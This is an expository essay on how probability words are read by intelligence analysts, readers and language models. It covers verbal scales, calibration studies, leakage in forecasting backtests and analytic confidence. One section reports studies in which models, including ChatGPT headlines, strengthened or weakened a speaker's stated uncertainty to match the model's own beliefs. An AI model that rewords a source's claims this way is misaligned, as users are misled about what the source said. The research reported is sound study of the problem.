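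Some analysts also had doubts about percentages. Don Mathis, who wrote the notices, said that they "did not always work well", and blamed poor training and the lack of consistent records of how often the judgments came true. Others warned that a percentage might suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's hunch could justify.

The trial seems to have ended because it lost its backers, so it is weak evidence that numbers fail in practice. Nobody compared the accuracy of judgments with and without percentages, or gave two groups of readers the same judgment, one in words and one in numbers, and asked what it meant to them.

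Some intelligence estimates still used numbers. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme defined five levels of likelihood, from "very low" for less than 10% to "very high" for more than 90%, and at least four national estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds or percentages. After the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, the agencies began printing a box that explained their terms. It gave two of them meanings that few readers outside intelligence would guess. "Might" meant that analysts were unable to assess the likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" referred to an improbable event with consequences serious enough to mention.

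### The American and British scales

Under the current American rules, ODNI tells analysts to use one of two sets of terms. It strongly discourages mixing them and requires a disclaimer from anyone who does. Britain has its own scale, the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for government analysts. The table shows the yardstick as British agencies have commonly printed it.

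| US terms, first set | US terms, second set | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
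| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American ranges touch, so an analyst who thinks something has a 20% chance can call it either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, which spares analysts from arguing over whether a claim belongs just above or just below a line but leaves no word for a 22% chance. The British scale also uses "realistic possibility" for chances of 40–50%. Kent wanted to ban phrases like this, and a reader without the table might take it to mean almost any probability.

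For the guarded plant, Kent's table would give a stronger impression than either modern scale. An 11% chance of weapons work falls in his range for "almost certainly not", while ODNI's term is "very unlikely" and the British one is "highly unlikely". A user who compared three assessments written to these standards could reasonably think the writers disagreed, although all had the same figure in mind.

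The wide ranges also hide changes. The assumed prior probability of weapons work was 20%, which an American analyst could call "very unlikely". A clean inspection lowers it to 11% and a second independent one to 6%, but the proper term is still "very unlikely". A user given only the official words would not learn that two inspections had cut the probability by more than two thirds.

This is more of a problem at the bottom of the scale than in the middle. "Likely" covers 55–80%, and few decisions depend on where in that range the probability falls. But "very unlikely" covers 5–20%, and someone deciding whether to live near the plant might well accept a 5% risk and refuse a 20% one. Claims about well-hidden activities often fall at the bottom of the scale, because a sensible prior is low and the evidence is weak.

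### Whether readers follow the tables

A scale works only if readers use it, and without prompting they don't. In Wark's survey, the most common figure for "unlikely" was 20%, which gave an agreed range of 10–30%, while ODNI's range is 20–45%. An analyst following ODNI's scale who writes "unlikely" for a 40% chance will therefore mislead most readers who rely on ordinary usage.

In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested ways to close this gap. In an online study, they showed 924 people statements containing the ODNI terms and asked what probabilities the statements conveyed. One group saw no guidance, and its answers matched the official ranges 32% of the time. A second group could click to open the full table and a third could see the range by hovering over the term, but neither helped much. A fourth group saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely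 (5–20%)", and its answers matched 66% of the time.

Readers gave the right range more often when it was printed in the sentence, but a third of their answers still missed it. A glossary one click away barely helped. Some of the readers who missed the range may have deliberately substituted their own view of the event for the author's. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), a study of language models, reports that Wintle and colleagues also found that readers strayed further from the official meanings of negative terms such as "unlikely".

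A chatbot's user is even less able to interpret these terms than the reader of an intelligence report, who may have had some training in them. The user doesn't know whether the model is following ODNI's table, the British one or neither. If a developer wants a model to use a standard scale, the experiment suggests that the model should print the range every time.

### The dispute over false precision

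If numbers have to appear anyway, a writer might as well give a percentage and leave out the words. The traditional objection is that "63%" looks like a measurement when it is one person's impression. This objection combines two claims, that forecasters can't make such fine distinctions and that readers will trust the figure too much.

An experimenter can test the claim about forecasters by rounding many of their forecasts. This means replacing each percentage with a value that stands for a whole range, as a word like "likely" does. If the fine distinctions were only noise, rounding should not make the forecasts less accurate.

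An invented example shows why. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen with probability q and a forecaster always says r, the average score is:

q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. Suppose one group of events happens 6% of the time and an equally large group 18% of the time, and the forecaster states these figures correctly. Replacing both with "very unlikely", scored as 12%, adds 0.06², or 0.0036, to the average score, making it about 3.5% worse. If the forecaster was wrong to distinguish the groups, and both happen 12% of the time, the same rounding improves the average score by 0.0036.

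Friedman, Baker and colleagues ran this kind of test on 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They report that rounding the forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including those that intelligence analysts currently have to use, consistently reduced their accuracy. So the rounding removed real information contained in the forecasters' finer distinctions. The researchers recommend adding numerical estimates to verbal descriptions.

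This is strong evidence that some people can usefully distinguish more than about seven levels of probability in world politics. It is weaker evidence about secrets, because tournament organisers have to choose questions whose answers will become known, and forecasters can improve by learning those answers. The truth about a hidden activity may never come out, so whether anyone can make equally fine distinctions about one remains an open question.

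The 11% figure for the guarded plant assumes a detection probability of 0.5. With the same prior, detection probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8 would give figures from 18% down to 5%. That is almost exactly ODNI's range for "very unlikely", so the official term, with its range printed beside it, is about as precise as the evidence allows here. Stating 11% without its assumptions would suggest too much precision.

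The tournament also didn't test the claim about readers, since it measured how well people forecast, not how others understood their forecasts. The DIA's analysts may have been right that some readers treat any percentage as a calculation. But words can mislead too, because readers can interpret them to fit what they already believe. A range such as "roughly 5–20%" largely avoids both problems.

A reviewer for the CIA's journal wrote that Friedman takes the familiar arguments against numbers and "knocks them down one by one". A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly was less convinced, because Friedman says little about who in government should adopt his standard, and how. This objection has less force for language models. Kent couldn't get his colleagues to adopt one convention in fourteen years, but a developer can set one for millions of answers without having to persuade colleagues.

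### How language models interpret probability words

A model learns these words from the writing of people who use them inconsistently, so it could pick up almost any meaning. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to translate eleven expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. The models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, they used figures for people from the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, who had reviewed 20 earlier studies.

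On average the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and gave nearly identical values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others somewhat higher values than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

The human average of 37% is misleading, though, because few people have that figure in mind. Some take "possible" to mean a chance near zero, and others a chance near 50%. The models' average is close to the second reading. A model that says weapons work is "possible" may therefore alarm one user and reassure another, and changing how the model understands the word would not fix this. Kent's advice to avoid the word whenever one can give odds still seems right.

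The models also treated "likely" and "unlikely" more symmetrically than people did. If the two words were exact opposites, their values would add up to 100. They add up to about 85 for people and about 96 for the models. ODNI's ranges for the two words are symmetrical, so in this respect the models are closer to the official scale than to ordinary readers.

People will therefore tend to hear a lower probability than a model intends. In an example from Petridis and colleagues, a medical assistant calls side effects "unlikely" and leaves the patient too confident. The evidence is weak for their abstract's claim that the upward shift particularly affects negative expressions. The shift was only about two percentage points larger for negative words than for positive ones. That difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and it was not significant when the models had to explain their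 answers. Disagreement among readers is a much larger source of error.

Another test measured how consistently each model converted between numbers and words. The experimenters gave the model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word or phrase. In a separate query, they gave it that word or phrase and asked for a number. The score was the average difference between the two numbers.

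| Model | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable, because a limited vocabulary can't express every number. With k equally spaced values, each covers a range 100/k wide, and the average distance to its middle is a quarter of that width, or 25/k. The last two models in the table did worse than a model that ignored the question and always returned 50, which would have an average error of 25.

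The same reasoning gives a standard for judging the better models. Suppose that a writer and a reader both follow ODNI's table exactly, the reader always assumes the middle of the range, and every percentage from 1 to 99 is equally common. The reader would then be off by about 4.7 points on average. GPT-5.5's average error was 4.5 points, so it was about as consistent with itself as this writer and reader would be with each other, partly because it used fifteen distinct levels instead of seven.

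Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it sometimes produced nonsense. One small model, gpt-oss-20b, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% in some trials because it was estimating how often the prompt's exact text would occur in ordinary writing. The experiment used only one wording for each prompt, so other phrasings might give different results. It also presented the words without any claim attached.

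Earlier models matched people less closely in a comparison that did use sentences. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of 17 expressions, and GPT-4, though more capable, differed on 12. GPT-4 matched the typical human answer for "almost certain" and "about even", but was 15 points away for "likely" and 10 for "unlikely".

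The models' answers also depended on the language of the prompt. GPT-3.5's median value for "we doubt" differed by 65 points between English and Chinese, and GPT-4's differed by 40. Newer models may have closed this gap, but a developer who checks a scale only in English shouldn't assume that it works in other languages.

Tang and colleagues also tested the reverse task. They showed GPT-4 a sample of past measurements, such as the heights of twenty specimens, and asked it to choose the word that best described the chance that the next one would fall within some range. GPT-4 did much better than random guessing but was far from consistent. Asking it to reason step by step improved its results on only one of the four measures.

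### When a model's beliefs change the speaker's word

A model often has to report how sure someone else is. If an intelligence agency writes that a guarded plant is "probably" making weapons, the model's summary should keep "probably" even if the model thinks the agency is wrong.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models could distinguish the two. They first asked 94 people to interpret sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Nobody could know whether these statements were true, so the answers reflected only the expression of uncertainty, such as "likely". Seven of the ten models interpreted these expressions much as people did.

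Belem and colleagues then used statements widely known to be true or false, such as ones naming the capital of Peru. A statement's truth shouldn't affect the response, because the task is to say how sure the speaker is. But the models tended to give the same word a higher value when the statement was true than when it was false. People did this too, but much less.

Two headlines that ChatGPT wrote in June 2024 show how this can affect a summary. One passage said scientists thought it "probable" that human activity was the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT's headline said they "conclude" it. An otherwise similar passage said scientists thought it "probable" that early vaccination increased the chance of autism, and ChatGPT's headline said the study "suggests" a "possible link".

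The second headline misreports what the imaginary scientists said, though many readers will prefer it because the claim about vaccines is false and a cautious headline does less harm. A better summary would use the scientists' own word and then add that other evidence contradicts them. A model's belief about a hidden activity is much less reliable than its belief about vaccines, and a user who reads that an agency found weapons work "possible" has no way to discover that the agency wrote "probably".

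The models tested were from 2024, so the size of the effect has very likely changed. The test is still worth repeating, because a model that has learned to doubt exile groups or governments could weaken their statements in the same way without openly disagreeing.

### Words that do not match a model's accuracy

These experiments all measure what a word means to a model. A user also needs to know how often the model is right when it uses the word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, prompted models to include expressions of uncertainty in their answers to science, medical and mathematical questions. They then fitted a value to each expression to best predict which answers were correct. They compared these values with the meanings that people gave to 115 expressions in earlier psychological studies.

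For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, the two sets of values were far apart:

| Expression | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Value for people |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

There is little reason to trust the individual figures for GPT-4o. They imply that its answers were more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "almost certain", and that the answers it called "likely" were always wrong, which is hard to believe. Two other expressions also have exactly the same fitted value as "very likely", which suggests that GPT-4o used some of these words too rarely for a good estimate.

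The broader result is more convincing. Duan and colleagues measured how well the words separated right answers from wrong ones, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 0.41 when they interpreted its words as people would, so its wrong answers tended to be worded slightly more confidently than its right ones. When they instead fitted the words' values to the model, the score rose to about 0.6, which is still poor.

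GPT-4o is an old model, and school mathematics has little in common with secret weapons programmes. But the experiment shows a fault that neither Kent's table nor ODNI's can correct. A model could always use the word that either table assigns to 11%, even if half the claims it rates at 11% turn out to be true.

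## Checking estimates whose answers may never be known

Checking a model's calibration requires known outcomes, which are rarely available for secret activities. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, explains that judgments about national security are hard to score because important events are rare, officials seldom state explicit probabilities, and governments often classify the judgments that matter most.

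Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as scoring forecasts about public events, studying secrets that have since come out, testing the model on old cases with the outcome hidden, or checking whether its answers are consistent. These are all worth doing, but a model could do well on all of them and still be badly calibrated about secrets.

### The Brier score

The usual measure is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, known as the Brier score. For an estimate of 11%:

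- If the plant is making weapons, the score is (0.11 − 1)², or about 0.79.
- If it is not, the score is (0.11 − 0)², or about 0.01.

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A single score means little, because a sensible estimate of 11% will score 0.79 if the claim turns out to be true. Researchers therefore average scores over many claims.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models' stated confidence, points out that this score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 11% can expect a score of about 0.098 (lower is better) by saying 11%, 0.110 by rounding down to zero, and 0.134 by saying 30% to be safe.

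A good average may only mean that the questions were easy. Statisticians therefore split it into parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance is the score someone would get by always stating the overall rate at which such events happen. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Someone who always states the overall rate has no calibration error, but also no discrimination. For example, a model that gave 11% for every suspicious building might be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help anyone tell the buildings apart.

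### Canadian analysts and NATO officials

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had recorded a numerical probability for each forecast in the internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside the division later decided what had happened. The average Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for variance, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The forecast was on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases.

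The analysts were underconfident. On average their probabilities were about 7.6 percentage points closer to 50% than the results justified, and the gap was wider for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their work to sceptical managers and officials. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

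Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Mandel and Barnes raised the odds of each forecast to the power 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%, and this cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. The same correction would turn the 11% estimate for the guarded plant into about 1%. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts. The warning applies to models too, because making an overconfident model's estimates more extreme would make them worse.

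It is unclear how much of this applies to hidden activities, because the researchers could score only 39% of the 3,881 judgments they started with. A quarter of the original judgments were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, and none of these were scored. They were probably the closest to "the plant is making weapons", which is also a claim about the world as it is. Mandel and Barnes tested the effect of dropping forecasts with vague wording or unclear outcomes. Adding either group back, with 50% standing in for the unknowns, raised the average score only to 0.097 or 0.090. This is reassuring about the forecasts, but the check did not cover the explanations.

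The officials in Friedman's own study did much worse. He collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials, most of them from NATO countries and their partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better by making every judgment less certain. They were similarly overconfident about the present and the future. They were also especially prone to false positives, which could lead them to give too much credence to an exile group's allegation.

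Friedman's officials gave quick individual answers in a survey, while managers and colleagues reviewed the Canadian forecasts before publication. Review probably explains some of the difference in results, but the questions and the people also differed. A chatbot's immediate answer seems closer to the survey answers. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

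### Language models on questions with known answers

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. They measured each model's confidence in three ways: from the probabilities it assigned to its own words, from a number it gave when asked, and from the hedging in its answer, which a second model scored. The score based on hedging beat the next-best method by roughly 10% on both calibration and separating right answers from wrong ones.

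This result is surprising, since Duan and colleagues found GPT-4o's hedging words to be a poor guide to its accuracy. But it only shows an improvement over two weak alternatives. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the second model's judgment only on a small scale, and that this model gave high uncertainty scores to small models' garbled answers, which were often wrong anyway.

The study also found that accurate models were not always well calibrated. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate but was poorly calibrated, while a version of Qwen3 that got about 67% of the questions right was among the best at estimating its own uncertainty. Taken together, the models were over 10% better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. Questions about weapons programmes have more in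 common with history than with physics, so models may also be worse at judging their own answers to them.

Conversation makes the problem worse. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that how five commercial models expressed uncertainty depended heavily on the subject and the conversational context, with calibration errors of up to 44%.

More recent results are mixed. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models forecast football matches and showed no consistent calibration bias. They were also more accurate when they stated more confidence, picking the right result 49.8% of the time when least confident and 73.1% when most confident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a model that estimated its own chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates on 87 problems averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54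 solutions, but it solved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had said 50% every time, although it ranked a problem it could solve above one it couldn't about 71% of the time.

These results suggest that good calibration on one kind of question is weak evidence of good calibration on another. A user who hears that a model is "well calibrated" should ask what kinds of questions its forecasts were tested on.

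### How secrets differ from forecasting questions

Models have improved quickly at forecasting public events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams on new questions. Ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

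These measure overall accuracy, which combines calibration and discrimination. Models can still have a systematic bias, as three older ones did in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). Events they gave about a 50% chance typically happened less than half the time. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field, reports that fitting a correction to bots' past forecasts improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Such a correction requires a record of outcomes.

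All of these findings, from the Canadian forecasts to the geometry conjectures, concern only questions that can be resolved. Calibration is probably harder for secrets, because the people running the guarded plant may be leaving false evidence and no scheduled event will reveal whether the model was right.

Forecasters of public events can also use other people's estimates. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current prediction market price for some questions. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than the price they received and that none had reliably beaten it. An entrant could therefore do quite well by copying the market. A market about a hidden activity is hard to run because it can't pay anyone until somebody establishes the truth.

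### The bias in exposed secrets

Methods for estimating secret activities can be tested on secrets that have since come out, because their answers are now known. But whether a secret comes out may depend on what it is, so these cases may not be representative of the secrets that stay hidden.

Suppose 900 plants like the guarded one have each had a clean inspection, and 100 of them are making weapons. The truth eventually emerges at 60% of the weapons plants, through defectors and captured files, but at only 20% of the innocent ones, because few people try to prove that a vaccine factory made only vaccines. Historians will then know of 60 weapons plants and 160 innocent ones. Weapons work took place at 27% of these plants, so a model that correctly estimated 11% every time appears to have underestimated the probability.

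The bias can also run the other way. If guilty governments destroy their files and innocent ones invite inspectors in, the truth might emerge at 20% of the weapons plants and 60% of the others. That leaves 20 weapons plants and 480 innocent ones, or 4%, and the same model now looks alarmist. In general:

odds among settled cases = true odds × (exposure rate of true claims ÷ exposure rate of false claims)

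Nobody can measure the last factor directly, since that would require knowing the answers to cases that were never resolved. A model trained on exposed secrets would learn the 27% or the 4%.

Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing cases before looking at how they turned out. Miller (2022) came close to this in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, which scores declassified US estimates from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons. These estimates covered countries that never sought a bomb as well as those that did, so the sample did not depend on a scandal, though it was limited to documents the government had released.

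| US judgments that a country certainly had or would have nuclear ambitions | Number | Share that proved true |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 14 | 43% |
| 1960–66 | 31 | 94% |
| Whole period | 45 | 78% |

The improvement is striking but based on small numbers. Another 21% of all the assessments used words such as "could" or "might" and were too vague to score. Scholarly lists also differ on which countries had sought the bomb, so about 78% of the testable assessments were right according to one list and 75% according to another.

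### Hiding the answer from the model

A researcher could give a model only the evidence available in 1958 and ask it to judge the same countries. But the model's training data includes what happened next. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) calls a question eligible for leakage if it resolved before the model's training cut-off, because the model may have memorized the outcome. That includes questions about any secret exposed before the cut-off.

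Telling the model to forget doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), this is because models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. Its remedy is to split the model's reasoning into separate claims, check the date of the information behind each one, and make the model rewrite its answer using only the claims that pass.

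Web searches can also leak later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked 393 forecasting questions using Google's filter for pages published before a given date. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% a page gave away the answer. These leaks occur because pages get updated without a new date and sidebars link to newer stories. Models that read pages with strong leaks had an average Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.24 for clean pages (lower is better), a difference large enough to make a mediocre forecaster look excellent.

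The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has four defences against leaked answers. It filters searches by date, uses a model to screen the results, restricts other tools to the permitted dates, and blocks the websites that publish the answers. This should catch most direct leaks, but search engines can leak in less obvious ways. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, a search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned a page explaining how the Electoral College works, which had little to do with that date until the events of 6 January 2021.

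The choice of question can also leak information. The same paper notes that questions written from news reports favour events that happened, because newspapers rarely report that nothing unusual occurred. Someone who includes a question about an obscure factory in a test of historical secrets probably picked that factory for a reason, so a model could learn to guess "yes" without reading the evidence.

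### Checks that need no answer

Coherence checks avoid these problems because they don't use the outcome. If a model gives a 30% chance that the plant is making weapons and, in a separate conversation, a 90% chance that it is not, its estimates are inconsistent, since the two should add up to 100%.

Fixing this kind of error improves the score whatever the truth is, and it requires no new information about the plant. Taking ten percentage points off each estimate gives 20% and 80%. If the plant is making weapons, the sum of the two Brier scores falls from 1.30 to 1.28. If it isn't, the sum falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Mandel and Barnes cite earlier work in which a similar adjustment, applied to small sets of related estimates, improved both calibration and discrimination.

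This check improves estimates only slightly, and the improvement stops once the probabilities add up to 100%. A model that gives 80% for weapons and 20% against passes, even if it gives the same answer for every vaccine factory in the world. Researchers can make the check stricter by asking about more explanations, or by testing whether the model lowers a 20% probability of weapons to 11% after an inspection with a 50% chance of detecting them finds nothing. But a model with a badly chosen prior can do all this arithmetic correctly and still be wrong every time.

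Asking several models and looking for agreement has a similar weakness. Models learn from much of the same text, so they may share a mistake. If three models learned from the same newspaper story about the guarded plant, their estimates are not independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* studies how strongly models' forecasting errors are correlated.

### A test built from old secrets

A workable test would combine these methods so that the weaknesses of one don't go unnoticed. It might run as follows:

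1. Choose cases by a fixed rule, such as every country named in a declassified series of estimates. Keep the cases that nobody has settled, and report how many there are.
2. Build a file of dated evidence for each case from scanned documents and frozen copies of web pages, with no live search. Include the denials and the failed inspections as well as the accusations.
3. Prefer secrets that came out after the model's training cut-off. For older ones, change the names and places, then ask the model at the end which case it thinks it was reading about. Set aside those it recognises.
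4. Ask for a probability before any evidence and again after each document. Count a refusal as 50%. *ConfidenceBench* similarly scores refusals as random guesses, because leaving them out would flatter a model that refuses the hard questions.
5. Compare the Brier scores with those of the original analysts, and with a forecaster who always states the overall rate. Then repeat the calculation on the assumption that true claims were three times as likely to come out as false ones, and again with the ratio reversed.

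The estimates a model makes before seeing any evidence also serve as a check for leaks. If the model can identify the guilty countries from the disguised questions alone, it is probably remembering the cases or using clues in the wording.

Asking the model for an estimate after each document lets researchers test how it uses evidence, as well as how accurate its final estimate is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does this for biology with β, the number by which researchers would have to multiply the model's updates to match the outcomes. A β below 1 means the model overreacts. If a clean inspection halves the model's odds of weapons work, for example, its probability falls from 20% to 11%. With a β of 0.5, the log-odds should have moved only half as far, which would have cut the odds by about 29% and left the probability at 15%. β could be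 the test's most useful result, because a habit of overreacting to defectors or inspections might carry over to new cases even where the model's priors do not.

The sample would be small. Miller's 199 testable assessments cover only 34 named countries and a few groupings, with 20 each for Japan and West Germany, so they are far from independent. Even if a model correctly gave each of 100 independent claims an 11% chance, anywhere from about 5 to 17 could easily turn out true. The test could expose a model whose "90%" claims are true only 58% of the time, but it couldn't distinguish 11% from 15%.

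It also couldn't show how a model performs on secrets that never come out. Those secrets may be the best hidden, and the repeated calculations in step 5 only show how much the result depends on a guess about them. Success with Cold War archives wouldn't prove much about a present-day government that knows people consult chatbots and plants stories online for the chatbots to find. We also couldn't tell from even a perfect score whether the guarded plant is one of the 11 in a hundred.

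## Confidence as a separate statement from likelihood

The 11% estimate for the guarded plant rests on one inspection and two assumed numbers. Another analyst might also reach 11% after years of studying such plants and interviewing the inspectors. Both analysts would call weapons work very unlikely, but a surprising new report should move the first estimate much further than the second. Intelligence agencies use the term "analytic confidence" for how sound and complete the basis for a judgment is, as distinct from how likely the judgment is to be true.

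### The same 50% from two tosses and from forty

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, a study of how language models revise their beliefs, illustrate the difference with a coin that may be biased. Suppose an observer who at first considers every possible bias equally probable sees k heads in n tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is then:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

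An observer who has seen one head in two tosses estimates the chance of heads at 2/4, and one who has seen twenty heads in forty estimates it at 21/42, so both say 50%. If the next toss is a head, the first observer's estimate rises to 3/5, or 60%, while the second's rises only to 22/43, or about 51%.

### Why US analysts must use two sentences

Under ODNI's standards, analysts should explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment. Their confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic. An analyst who uses a label such as "high confidence" must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood, "to avoid confusion".

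"We assess with low confidence that the plant is very unlikely to be making weapons" could mean that the analysts have little evidence, or that they doubt their own conclusion, in which case weapons work may be fairly likely. Under the rule, they would write: "Weapons work at the plant is very unlikely (5–20%). We have low confidence in this judgment, because it depends on one inspection and we do not know how thorough it was." The stated reason is probably more useful to a reader than the label "low confidence."

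The rule grew out of complaints from senior officials that the statements of confidence in their reports were confusing, according to a National Intelligence University study that ODNI (2024) released under a freedom-of-information request. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts to state confidence separately from likelihood in joint estimates and in the president's daily briefing. The 2015 version of ICD 203 extended this to all the agencies.

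Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences didn't settle what "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence meant. The 2007 version of ICD 203 had required analysts to state their confidence but hadn't defined the term, so each agency wrote its own guidance. All the agencies gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore read the same file and choose different labels, especially on a hidden activity, where deception is always possible.

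Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default. A label that goes on most judgments tells readers very little about any one of them.

Two invented forecasts in the study show how confidence and likelihood are related. According to the study, a forecaster can say "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then state moderate confidence, but it would be "nonsensical" to say "almost certainly will invade" and then state low confidence.

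Whether that is right depends on what confidence means. If low confidence means having little evidence about the particular case, it can sensibly accompany an extreme probability. A doctor can be almost certain that a patient doesn't have a very rare disease without having examined the patient. But if low confidence means that the right probability could be almost anything, the study has a point, because for a claim to be 97% probable on average, there can be at most a 6% chance that the right figure is 50% or lower.

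The study, which used information up to April 2019, listed four options for the agencies: improve the guidance, rework the concept of confidence levels, replace them, or do nothing. According to the study, the problem was probably the concept itself, which better guidance would not fix.

### Three meanings of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, propose a way to rebuild it. They argue that one label hides three separate questions, which have different answers for the guarded plant:

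- How reliable is the available evidence? They mean how far the judgment depends on evidence about this case and how far on the analyst's starting assumptions. For the plant the answer is poor, since a prior of 50% instead of 20% would turn 11% into 33%.
- How wide is the range of reasonable opinion? With the prior fixed at 20%, people who disagreed about the inspection could defend anything from 5% to 18%.
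- How far might new information move the judgment? Quite far, if anyone can get it. A second inspection could nearly halve the figure or prove that weapons work was under way.

The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the last two matter. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team was 95% sure that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When President Obama asked about the gap, Morell explained that the mistaken judgments on Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Obama had asked for more information in autumn 2010, but by the following spring the agencies had run out of practical ways to get it, and waiting risked alerting the people inside. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that this change decided the timing of the raid, although the agencies were still unsure who lived in the compound.

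Friedman and Zeckhauser's example of unreliable evidence is less clear. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor Syria was building at al-Kibar was "of course" part of a weapons programme, but that he had only low confidence in this because the agency couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack. Friedman and Zeckhauser first say the analysts had no reliable evidence, but later say the analysts had more reliable evidence about al-Kibar than about bin Laden. Hayden's low confidence seems to have been about the wider programme, not the reactor itself.

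To find out whether officials respond to these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 students at the National War College, most of them US military officers and civilian security officials. Each student read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel. The descriptions varied in probability by 15 percentage points and, independently, in each of the three kinds of confidence.

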